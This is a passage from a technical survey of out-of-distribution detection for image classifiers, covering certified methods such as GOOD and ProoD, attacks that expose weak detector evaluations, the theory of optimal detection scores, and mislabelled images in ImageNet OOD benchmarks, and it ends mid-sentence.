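IBP first gives an upper bound $\overline{d}_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence anywhere in the allowed set is then at most

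$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\overline{d}_{kl}}}$$

If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence over ten classes can't exceed 23.2%. For the CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee on which outlier exposure and CCU became overconfident, a GOOD network guarantees a confidence below 22.7%.

Minimising this formula directly fails early in training, when the bounds are enormous. GOOD instead takes the largest of the bounds, a, and minimises

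$$\log\left(\frac{a^2}{2}+1\right)$$

on the outliers, alongside the usual loss on the task images. The logarithm damps large values, so a = 1,000 gives a loss of only 13.1. Near zero the loss behaves like a²/2, which still rewards small improvements. Training also raises ε gradually.

Bitterwolf and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and removed the CIFAR images, but some pictures of cats, ships and other CIFAR-10 objects remained. A network can guarantee low confidence around a picture of a cat only by lowering its confidence on cats in general. The quantile variants reduce this problem. GOOD-100 applies the bound to all outliers, while GOOD-80 applies it only to the 80% in each batch with the lowest bounds. For the rest, GOOD-80 trains for low confidence on the unaltered image alone.

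The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks of the same shallow design, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images and ε = 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
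| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD-80 is provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case, because its guarantee is well above what outlier exposure achieves under attack. GOOD-100 has a stronger guarantee but is much worse on unaltered images. ACET has the best adversarial AUROC, but no proof supports it.

An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five points more than GOOD. In the table, normal training of the same shallow network also gives 90.1%, so the loss comes almost entirely from the design that IBP requires rather than from training on the bound.

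The guarantees are much stronger on easier tasks. On SVHN with ε = 0.03, GOOD-100 had an accuracy of 96.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3% on all four sets of unfamiliar images. On MNIST, its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on handwritten letters, which it had not seen in training, compared with 75.0% on the letters for ACET. But at ε = 0.3, GOOD-100's guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 3.3%.

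### ProoD: a small certified network beside an ordinary one

GOOD bounds the whole classifier, which therefore has to be shallow. GOOD also has to bound the difference between every pair of logits, and CIFAR-100 has 10,000 ordered pairs. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. They presented their alternative, ProoD, in 2021 and published the final version at NeurIPS 2022.

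ProoD gives the proof to a separate network with only five layers, the discriminator. It takes 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network, and estimates the probability d(x) that an image belongs to the task. As in CCU, the final prediction mixes the classifier's probabilities $q_y(x)$ with uniform ones:

$$p(y\mid x)=d(x)\,q_y(x)+\frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

An attacker may be able to push the classifier to complete certainty, but $q_y(x)$ can never exceed 1. Therefore

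$$p(y\mid x)\le d(x)+\frac{1-d(x)}{K}=\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,d(x)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the discriminator and rises with d, so an upper bound on d over the allowed set gives an upper bound on the confidence. With ten classes and d at most 0.3, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. The proof works for any classifier architecture.

The discriminator computes a single score g(x) and turns it into $d(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Training minimises

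$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-g(x)}\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)}\right)\right]$$

where x is a task image, z an outlier and $\overline{g}(z)$ the IBP upper bound on the score around z. The network needs one bound per outlier, however many classes the task has. The developer then freezes the discriminator and trains the classifier with outlier exposure on the mixed probabilities. On unaltered unfamiliar images, the classifier is already unsure, and the discriminator matters mainly when an attack has misled the classifier.

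Training the discriminator on equal numbers of task images and outliers tends to make d low even for task images, which hurts ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to g before training the classifier. With Δ = 3, the odds that an image belongs to the task rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A bound of 0.3 on d becomes 0.90, and the confidence bound rises from 37% to 91%. The guarantee can still help separate task images from outliers if confidence on many task images exceeds 91%, but it no longer means the network is unsure.

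A developer can also attach a discriminator to a finished classifier without retraining it. As with CCU, the mixing leaves every prediction unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. Meinke and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from RobustBench, which kept its robust accuracy of 58.5% and gained guarantees on unfamiliar images.

### Negative weights against certainty far from the data

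The discriminator is a ReLU network, so it could assign a distant input a probability near 1 of belonging to the task. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by forcing every weight in the discriminator's output layer to be negative.

Along a ray from the origin, the input eventually stays in one affine region. Each output of the last hidden layer then follows a straight line. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so each line is either constant or rising. If at least one rises, its negative weight sends the score g towards minus infinity. The probability d then goes to 0, and every class probability approaches 1/K.

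Suppose the last hidden layer has two units with outputs 2α and 5, where α is the distance along the ray. With weights of −0.5 and −1 and a constant of 10, the score is 5 − α. At α = 10, d is 0.7% and, with ten classes, the confidence is at most 10.6%, however certain the classifier is.

If all the hidden outputs stay constant, so does d. The confidence then doesn't fall to 1/K, but it can't approach 100% either. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions with gradient attacks, and d fell to zero in all 100 directions they found.

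### How strong ProoD's guarantees are

The final paper contains two sets of CIFAR results. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive labels, so the main results use OpenImages, another large photo collection, for the outliers. An appendix keeps the older collection to allow a fair comparison with published networks. This table gives the appendix results for CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers (SVHN) at ε = 0.01:

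| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.53% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 95.20% | 99.6% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 91.48% | 95.3% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.13% | 94.2% | 67.4% | 37.5% |
| ProoD | 95.47% | 99.5% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

ProoD matches outlier exposure in accuracy and in performance on unaltered images. Its upper and lower bounds are only 0.6 points apart, so a better attack or a tighter proof could not change the result much.

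GOOD-80's true worst case is much less certain. This later test measured an adversarial AUROC of 63.9% on CIFAR-100 images, but the 2020 test had found 48.2%, so the later attack must have missed many altered images that the earlier one found. ACET's figure is doubtful for the same reason, especially since the CIFAR-100 version of ACET fell to 0.0% on house numbers.

The main results cover four sets of unfamiliar images for each task. Restricted ImageNet contains animal photographs at a higher resolution than CIFAR's images.

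| Task | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.91% | 94.99% | 38.2% to 58.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 77.16% | 9.0% to 22.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.10% | 97.25% | 52.7% to 67.4% |

The adversarial AUROCs are at most 1.4 points higher than the guaranteed ones. Six of the twelve guarantees are below 50%, and Meinke and colleagues say such guarantees are not yet useful in practice. They point out that the usual chance level of 50% is a harsh standard when an attacker alters every unfamiliar image. However, a detector that scored images at random would get 50% even against such an attacker, but it would be useless on unaltered images.

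The FPR shows the practical limit more clearly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepted 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and all of the attacked ones. On the other three sets, it accepted at least 98.7% of the attacked images. An attack only has to raise an image's confidence above that of the least confident 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and ProoD's bounds are too high to prevent this. Meinke and colleagues tried ten discriminator designs and found no link between the discriminator's size and the strength of the guarantee.

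### The failure of ATOM

ATOM was the strongest competing method without a proven guarantee. Chen and colleagues gave the network an extra class for outliers and trained it adversarially on the most informative ones. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 data, they drew 400,000 web images and sorted them by the probability the current network gave to the extra class. They skipped the 50,000 with the lowest probability and trained on the next 100,000.

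They attacked the finished network at ε = 8/255 and measured an average adversarial AUROC of 88.94% over six sets of unfamiliar images. A stronger version of PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, lowered the average to 83.78%. Under the weaker attack, the average and the results for the other five sets imply an AUROC of about 99.6% on the sixth set, house numbers.

Meinke and colleagues tested the trained network that Chen and colleagues had published. They allowed changes less than a third as large and measured 8.6% on house numbers. A network can't be more robust to large changes than to small ones, so the original attack had missed nearly all the successful changes. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison gave 0.2%.

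The two tests differed mainly in how thoroughly they searched. Meinke and colleagues combined APGD with a second version of PGD that started from seven points around each image, including a copy with reduced contrast and several with tiny amounts of noise. They found the choice of starting points crucial because some networks have gradients of exactly zero on many unfamiliar images.

In the original results, ATOM's AUROC on unaltered images was between 99.3% and 99.6% for two sets made from the same collection of scene photographs, one by cropping them and one by shrinking them. Under attack, it was 99.49% on the cropped images but 71.84% on the shrunken ones. Such a large difference between similar images suggests that the attack worked on the shrunken images but failed on the cropped ones.

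### Larger changes and certificates from added noise

GOOD and ProoD used ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, well below the 8/255 common in tests of ordinary robustness. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues attacked earlier detectors at 8/255 and altered the task images as well as the unfamiliar ones. Almost all the detectors did worse than chance. Some of their developers had tested only tiny changes, and others had attacked the classifier's decision instead of the detector's score.

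Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose a detector called ATD, which they train adversarially on task images, real outliers and artificial outliers from a generator. They test it with attacks, so their results are only upper bounds on its worst-case performance. ProoD's guarantee holds even for perturbations larger than the limit used in training. For CIFAR-100 images, its guaranteed AUROC falls from 46.1% at a perturbation size of 0.01 to 39.2% at 8/255.

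In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues added a diffusion model to ProoD. Their method, DISTRO, adds noise to each image and removes it in a single step before the classifier sees it. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the average adversarial AUROC rose from 64.22% to 83.24%. The guaranteed AUROC under the l-infinity distance stayed at about 59.5%, because it depends only on ProoD's discriminator. When they retrained the networks with the same architecture, the adversarial gain shrank to 7 points. Better attacks have sharply lowered the measured robustness of other diffusion defences, and may also remove part of DISTRO's gain.

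Franco and colleagues also offer a certificate under the l2 distance that works for any classifier. It uses randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. The average changes only slowly as the image changes. If the averaged confidence is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certificate covers all changes shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and limits the confidence to

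$$p+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 60% and their σ of 0.12, the certificate covers changes up to 0.03 and limits the confidence to 80%.

They report a guaranteed AUROC of 88.97% for DISTRO on this basis, but this figure isn't a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC. The size of the change covered by the guarantee varies from image to image, and once p exceeds about 66%, the limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Images with p of 50% or less get a score of zero without proof, although an attacker might be able to raise their confidence.

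## What out-of-distribution detectors estimate

Outlier exposure, CCU, ATOM, GOOD and ProoD all learn from unrelated images, called training outliers, but their loss functions look quite different. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what such detectors would compute if training reached the lowest possible loss. They found that several well-known methods estimate the same two quantities and differ mainly in how they combine them.

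### The best possible score

Let p(x|in) be the density of task images at an input x and p(x|out) the density of OOD images. Accepting the inputs around x adds p(x|in) to the share of task images the detector accepts and p(x|out) to the share of OOD images it accepts by mistake. To accept 95% of task images with as few mistakes as possible, the detector should start with the inputs where p(x|in) is largest relative to p(x|out) and work downwards. The best score is therefore the density ratio

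$$r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{in})}{p(x\mid \mathrm{out})}$$

or any increasing function of it.

A plain binary classifier learns such a function without estimating either density. Suppose a developer trains one to tell task images from outliers, and nine out of ten occurrences of some input are task images. If the classifier gives this input a probability q of belonging to the task, the total cross-entropy loss is −9 log q − log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. With λ outliers for every task image, the ideal output is

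$$p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)=\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues call this classifier a binary discriminator. They call two scores equivalent if both have the same AUROC for every possible pair of task and OOD distributions. They proved that this holds exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that equivalent scores also have the same FPR at 95% TPR. Three invented inputs to a CIFAR-10 detector show why:

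| Input | Density ratio | Discriminator, λ = 1 | Discriminator, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph of a pet | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Ship | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Pickup truck | 1 | 50% | 20% |

The truck class in CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks, so the last image is OOD. The three scores have different values but rank the inputs in the same order, so thresholding any of them can produce the same decisions. A score that ranked the pickup truck above the ship could not be equivalent to these three. If the ship were the only task image and the pickup truck the only OOD image, that score would have an AUROC of 0%, while the three scores would have an AUROC of 100%.

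The density ratio also explains why density models make poor detectors. If the outliers are uniform noise, p(x|out) is the same everywhere, and the ratio depends only on p(x|in). A perfect density model is then equivalent to a discriminator between task images and noise, and telling those apart does not require learning how a cat differs from a classroom. In tests on CIFAR-10, such a discriminator and two density models all separated uniform noise perfectly, but their average AUROCs over seven other outlier sets were 45.9% to 58.0%. On house numbers, the discriminator reached 71.2% and one of the density models 7.1%. Training against noise does little to constrain the scores of unfamiliar photographs, so methods that are equivalent in theory can score them very differently.

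### Where the class probabilities enter

One way to use outliers is to add a background class to the classifier. With K task classes and perfect training, the background class has probability 1 − p(in|x), and task class y has probability p(in|x) · p(y|x, in), where p(y|x, in) is the probability of y if x belongs to the task. Developers can turn these outputs into a score in two ways. Subtracting the background probability from 1 gives p(in|x), the optimal score. Taking the highest task-class probability instead gives a product:

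$$p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\cdot\max_y p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})$$

Outlier exposure has no output for unfamiliar images and instead trains for equal class probabilities on outliers. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, which is

$$p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})+\frac{1-p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

This is the same mixture that CCU and ProoD build into their design. Its largest value, the confidence, is

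$$p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,\mathrm{in})-\frac{1}{K}\right]+\frac{1}{K}$$

The subtraction of 1/K gives the class probabilities more influence than they have in the product score. With ten classes and λ = 1, the three example inputs now rank differently under each score:

| Input | Task probability | Top class, if from the task | Product score | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
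| Blurred pet | 90% | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| Ship | 80% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Pickup truck | 50% | 88% | 44% | 49% |

The image of the pet clearly belongs to the task, but outlier exposure ranks it below the pickup truck because the pet could be a cat or a dog.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. Every country uses the same design on one side, so with 20 countries the best prediction for that side is 5% each. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure also trains the network to predict 5% each for a chip, so its predictions can't separate the two, however different they look. The product score can, because it is 5% for the coin and 0% for the chip.

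Energy-based detection also estimates the task probability p(in|x), although it looks less like a binary discriminator. The energy is $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, computed from the logits, and training pushes it towards a low value on task images and a high value on outliers. With squared penalties, the ideal energy is the average of these two values, weighted by p(in|x) and 1 − p(in|x) respectively, so it falls steadily as p(in|x) rises.

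### What remains after equal training

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods on networks with the same architecture, training schedule and data augmentation. The outliers were nearly nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Every training step used 128 task images and 256 outliers. The shared network in the table has one output for each of the K classes and one for the discriminator, all computed from the same features.

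The figures are FPRs in percent, averaged over five runs except for normal training. The first four columns of figures use CIFAR-10 as the task, and the last uses CIFAR-100. Both averages leave out OpenImages.

| Method and score | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average, 7 sets | CIFAR-100 task, average, 6 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, confidence | 63.71 | 47.87 | 60.43 | 53.01 | 67.57 |
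| Outlier exposure, confidence | 2.75 | 11.42 | 54.35 | 15.49 | 35.16 |
| Background class, task probability | 0.05 | 3.86 | 73.03 | 19.18 | 31.12 |
| Background class, product | 1.09 | 8.48 | 55.41 | 15.96 | 35.54 |
| Shared network, task probability | 0.05 | 5.30 | 77.19 | 20.45 | 32.16 |
| Shared network, product | 0.95 | 8.77 | 57.14 | 16.28 | 33.13 |

As the theory predicts, the task probability is the best score on the OpenImages test set, the only one that matches the training outliers. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the task more closely, the task probability does worse than ordinary confidence, and multiplying it by the top class probability helps a lot. In both the CIFAR-10 averages and the results on individual test sets, the choice of score mostly matters more than the choice between a background class and a shared network.

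Every method trained on outliers in this way had an average FPR between 18.35% and 19.62% across five combinations of task and outlier collection, compared with 60.83% for normal training. No method was best in all five. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product score, with either a background class or a shared network, as the safest choice when the situation is unknown.

Sharing features between the discriminator and the classifier improved detection. When they trained the two as separate CIFAR-10 networks and combined them using outlier exposure's formula, the average FPR was 21.40%, compared with 16.06% for a shared network. Most of this gain came from a better discriminator, since combining the shared discriminator with the separately trained classifier gave 15.96%. They also report that sharing improves the classifier's accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Over five runs, the shared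 network's accuracy averaged 95.21% on CIFAR-10 and 77.11% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.16% and 77.16% in one run of normal training.

The discriminator can also learn from unlabelled task images. When only a tenth of CIFAR-10 was labelled, the shared network's discriminator had an average FPR of 28.43%, compared with 86.41% for outlier exposure, which could use only the labelled images.

The choice of outliers mattered much more than the choice of method. When the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, outlier exposure's FPR on CIFAR-100 images fell to 26.12%, probably because the CIFAR images originally came from that collection. When the training outliers were house numbers, the shared discriminator detected every house number in the test but accepted 77.04% of CIFAR-100 images. Even shrinking the outliers by a different method can ruin training, because the network learns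 to detect the resizing instead of the content.

A new method may therefore beat outlier exposure because it uses better outliers or a different training schedule. A convincing comparison would keep both fixed, include a background class or a shared discriminator, and repeat the training several times, since the average FPR varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 percentage points. ATOM uses an elaborate procedure to select its outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the task, its average FPR on unaltered images was 7.76%, compared with 7.47% for a plain background class trained on the same collection. The two networks had different architectures, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either.

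How a classifier is trained also affects the performance of detectors that developers add afterwards. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 of these detectors on one architecture, ResNet-50, trained in 56 ways. The results depended on the training recipe, and no detector was best for every recipe.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Most out-of-distribution detectors use a classifier trained only on images from its own task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of an ICML position paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is fundamentally flawed. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. An aeroplane looks like neither, but if it has a feature that the classifier uses to recognise dogs, the classifier may confidently label it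 "dog".

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) had already illustrated the problem with two input features, of which only the first determines the class. A network can ignore the second feature, so it may not distinguish an input of (1, 1000) from the training data, even though the second feature was always close to zero in training.

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of detector, one of which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a common distance measure separated the dogs from the task images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. To estimate the best any such detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both task and OOD images. Even with a very large network pretrained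 on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult ImageNet test. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

Other detectors use the network's uncertainty about the class, which isn't the same as uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the task. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure which label to choose, even though the photographs belong to the task. The AUROC for separating these photographs from OOD images was only about 60%.

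The Tübingen formulas support this part of the argument. A normally trained classifier estimates only p(y|x, in), which assumes that the image belongs to the task, and doesn't estimate p(in|x). Both groups also reject density alone as a score. Li and colleagues give an example in which task data and OOD data come from normal distributions centred at 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model of the task data ranks inputs by their closeness to 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. The ratio of task density to OOD density falls steadily as the input increases, and ranking by it gives an AUROC of 92.1%. A density model centred far below 0 produces the same ranking as the ratio, so a much worse model of the data can be a better detector.

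The criticism also applies to Bayesian methods. Their extra uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and it shrinks as the training data grow. When Li and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer, detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of an ordinary network.

They are also sceptical about training with outliers, the subject of the Tübingen analysis. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed on hamsters and mice. This agrees with the Tübingen experiment with house numbers as outliers, since a discriminator is optimal only for the outliers it has seen. But two classes of outliers are a very narrow sample. Training on millions of varied photographs as outliers cut the average FPR on new sets from 53%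 to between 15% and 21%, although more than half of the CIFAR-100 images still passed as familiar.

The two groups disagree more clearly about the value of class uncertainty. Li and colleagues treat it as an answer to a different question, while the Tübingen results show that it can improve a detector when the outliers don't cover the test images. The groups also disagree about how much outlier exposure lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw almost no loss on ordinary test images, but they used different outliers and did not test altered versions.

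### An explanation through feature interactions

Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also looked for a common mechanism behind differently designed methods, but in the network's use of the image rather than in its loss. They measure interactions, the effects that parts of an image have only in combination. If v is the network's output with all other parts masked, the interaction between parts a and b is

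$$I(\{a,b\})=v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

For example, two patches might together form a dog's ear. If the output is 0 with everything masked, 0.2 with only the first patch visible, 0.3 with only the second and 2 with both, the interaction between them is 2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.5. The order of an interaction is the number of parts involved.

Cheng and colleagues compared normal training with four methods designed to improve OOD detection. All four methods increased the relative strength of interactions that involve more than three quarters of an image's parts. Small patches, such as a bit of blue sky, occur in both task and OOD images, so they are little help in telling the two apart.

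They then trained networks with a penalty on high-order interactions. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 fell from 88.48% to 73.07%, and other networks also did much worse. A penalty on low-order interactions raised the ResNet-18's AUROC to 89.53%, but lowered the AUROC in four of the six combinations of network and task. High-order interactions therefore seem necessary for good detection, but having more of them doesn't reliably improve it. The penalty on high-order interactions may also have made the networks worse classifiers, which could explain part of the drop.

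This account fits Li and colleagues' observation that detection fails when task and OOD images share the features a network uses. Cheng and colleagues found that OOD images similar to the task also produced more similar interactions. Their results are more encouraging because changes to training made the interactions less similar. Their analysis rests on experiments with ResNet-type networks and, unlike the Tübingen analysis, doesn't derive an optimal score. The claim that a few interactions explain a network's output relies on a proof that, according to their supplement, assumes the network has no interactions of very high order. That assumption fits poorly with the importance they give to high-order interactions.

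## Mislabelled test images in ImageNet out-of-distribution benchmarks

Every comparison of detectors assumes that the test images counted as OOD really are OOD, but for ImageNet this was often false. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) drew 400 random images from each of eleven common test sets and looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no such object, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

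The benchmarks contain two kinds of error. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in the Places set does with "hay". In other cases the category itself does not overlap, but some of its photographs also show an object from an ImageNet class. Many pictures of "striped" textures show a zebra, and pictures of table knives often include a plate.

The table gives the share of such contaminated images in each set. The last two columns come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier, using each full set and then the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. Both columns give the lowest FPR among the 21 detectors.

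| Test set | Content | Contaminated | FPR, full set | FPR, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | Other ImageNet classes | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | Other ImageNet classes | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | Other ImageNet classes | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Other ImageNet classes | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
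| 360OpenSet | Classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a network | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

With samples of this size, the contamination shares are uncertain by up to about five percentage points, so the true share in SSB-easy could be slightly under half. The "other ImageNet classes" come from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. A class's name doesn't reliably show whether it overlaps with the usual 1,000. For instance, "police dog" is a separate class, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are among the 1,000.

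### How contamination changes scores and rankings

A test set counts every accepted image as an error, including those that show an ImageNet object. If c is the share of contaminated images, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its error rate on the truly OOD images, then

$$\text{measured FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

If half the images in an out-of-distribution test set actually show ImageNet objects, a perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet objects has a true error rate f of zero but a measured FPR of 0.5 × 95% = 47.5%. Its AUROC can't exceed about 75%, because the contaminated half scores as high as the real ImageNet images.

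The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong detector accepts 90% of the contaminated images and 20% of the others, while a weak one accepts 50% and 40%. On a half-contaminated set, the strong detector has a measured FPR of 55% and the weak one 45%. Bitterwolf and colleagues show the same effect in single photographs. In a picture of an empty desert road, a vision transformer (ViT) recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted that as a mistake. The older ResNet-50 recognised nothing, and the test counted its rejection of the image as correct.

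The figures for Places suggest that this matters in practice. A perfect detector would have a measured FPR of about 57% on the full set, but the best-scoring detector had 25.3%. Even if it matched the best detector on the truly OOD images, it accepted at most about 36% of the contaminated ones. Its FPR was therefore low partly because it missed ImageNet objects, and a different detector was best on the cleaned images.

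### NINCO: 5,879 images checked one by one

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 64 classes, 35 from the Species dataset and the rest from food photographs, scenes, household objects and newly collected pictures. They chose classes that were varied and hard to detect, so NINCO is not a random sample of the inputs a classifier might receive.

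Each ImageNet class has one or more names, and Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded from their OOD images anything that fits any of them. Sumatran orangutans, for example, do not count as OOD because the class's common name, "orangutan", covers them, even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals do count as OOD because they lack the external ears of ImageNet's "sea lion".

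They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, the software displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image. They removed any image that contained or might contain an ImageNet object, and any that didn't show the intended OOD object, such as a photograph of animal tracks. They also released the cleaned samples of the eleven older sets, 2,715 images in total.

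NINCO's main score is the average of the FPRs for its 64 classes. The classes range from 31 images of a clam to 176 of a salamander, so averaging over images would arbitrarily give the salamander almost six times the weight of the clam. Nobody knows how often each kind of unfamiliar object will appear in use, so weighting the classes equally is also only a convention. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for every class as well. Rozumnyi and colleagues average over images instead, so their NINCO figures aren't directly comparable.

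### Pretraining helps, but no detector suits every network

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on 26 classifiers. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence, and several others use its features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the training features vary in each direction. Its relative version subtracts the distance to the average features of all training images. The table gives the mean FPR on NINCO for some of the networks.

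| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 51.1% | 62.8% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, on web images and captions | 86.6% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
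| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million Google images | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% |

The ViT in the first row, combined with the Mahalanobis detector, had the best result of all. But the same detector did worse than plain confidence on 11 of the 26 networks. The relative Mahalanobis detector beat plain confidence on 22.

With the best detector for each network, every network pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a lower FPR (27.5% to 53.2%) than every network without pretraining (53.7% to 64.1%). The EfficientNet in the last row is among the most accurate networks, but its FPR was still 55.7% even with its best detector.

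ImageNet-21K contains many of NINCO's classes, so pretraining on it may already have exposed a network to them. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on those classes than on the others and found no substantial difference.

The average was 27.5%, but the rate varied widely between classes. The best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which networks often confuse with bagels. For several plant classes, it accepted no pictures. Better features could probably separate the seals, since a ViT trained on the 21,000 classes identified 92% of them as fur seals.

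### Failing on a black image

NINCO also comes with 17 synthetic unit tests of 400 images each. They include black, white and single-coloured images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and photographs with their pixels shuffled. A broken or covered camera could produce some of these, and any good detector should reject them. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failures separately, because a total failure on black images would barely change an average.

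Some of the best methods on photographs did badly on these tests. The Mahalanobis detector, its relative version and ViM, another feature-based method, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image but only 2.8% of images in a random single colour. The pretrained ViT passed all 17 tests with the same detector. Methods that compare features only by direction, not length, failed several tests on just 7 of the 26 networks.

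### Why the length of the features matters

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced both problems, the uneven results and the failures on simple images, to the length of the feature vector. The Mahalanobis detector computes

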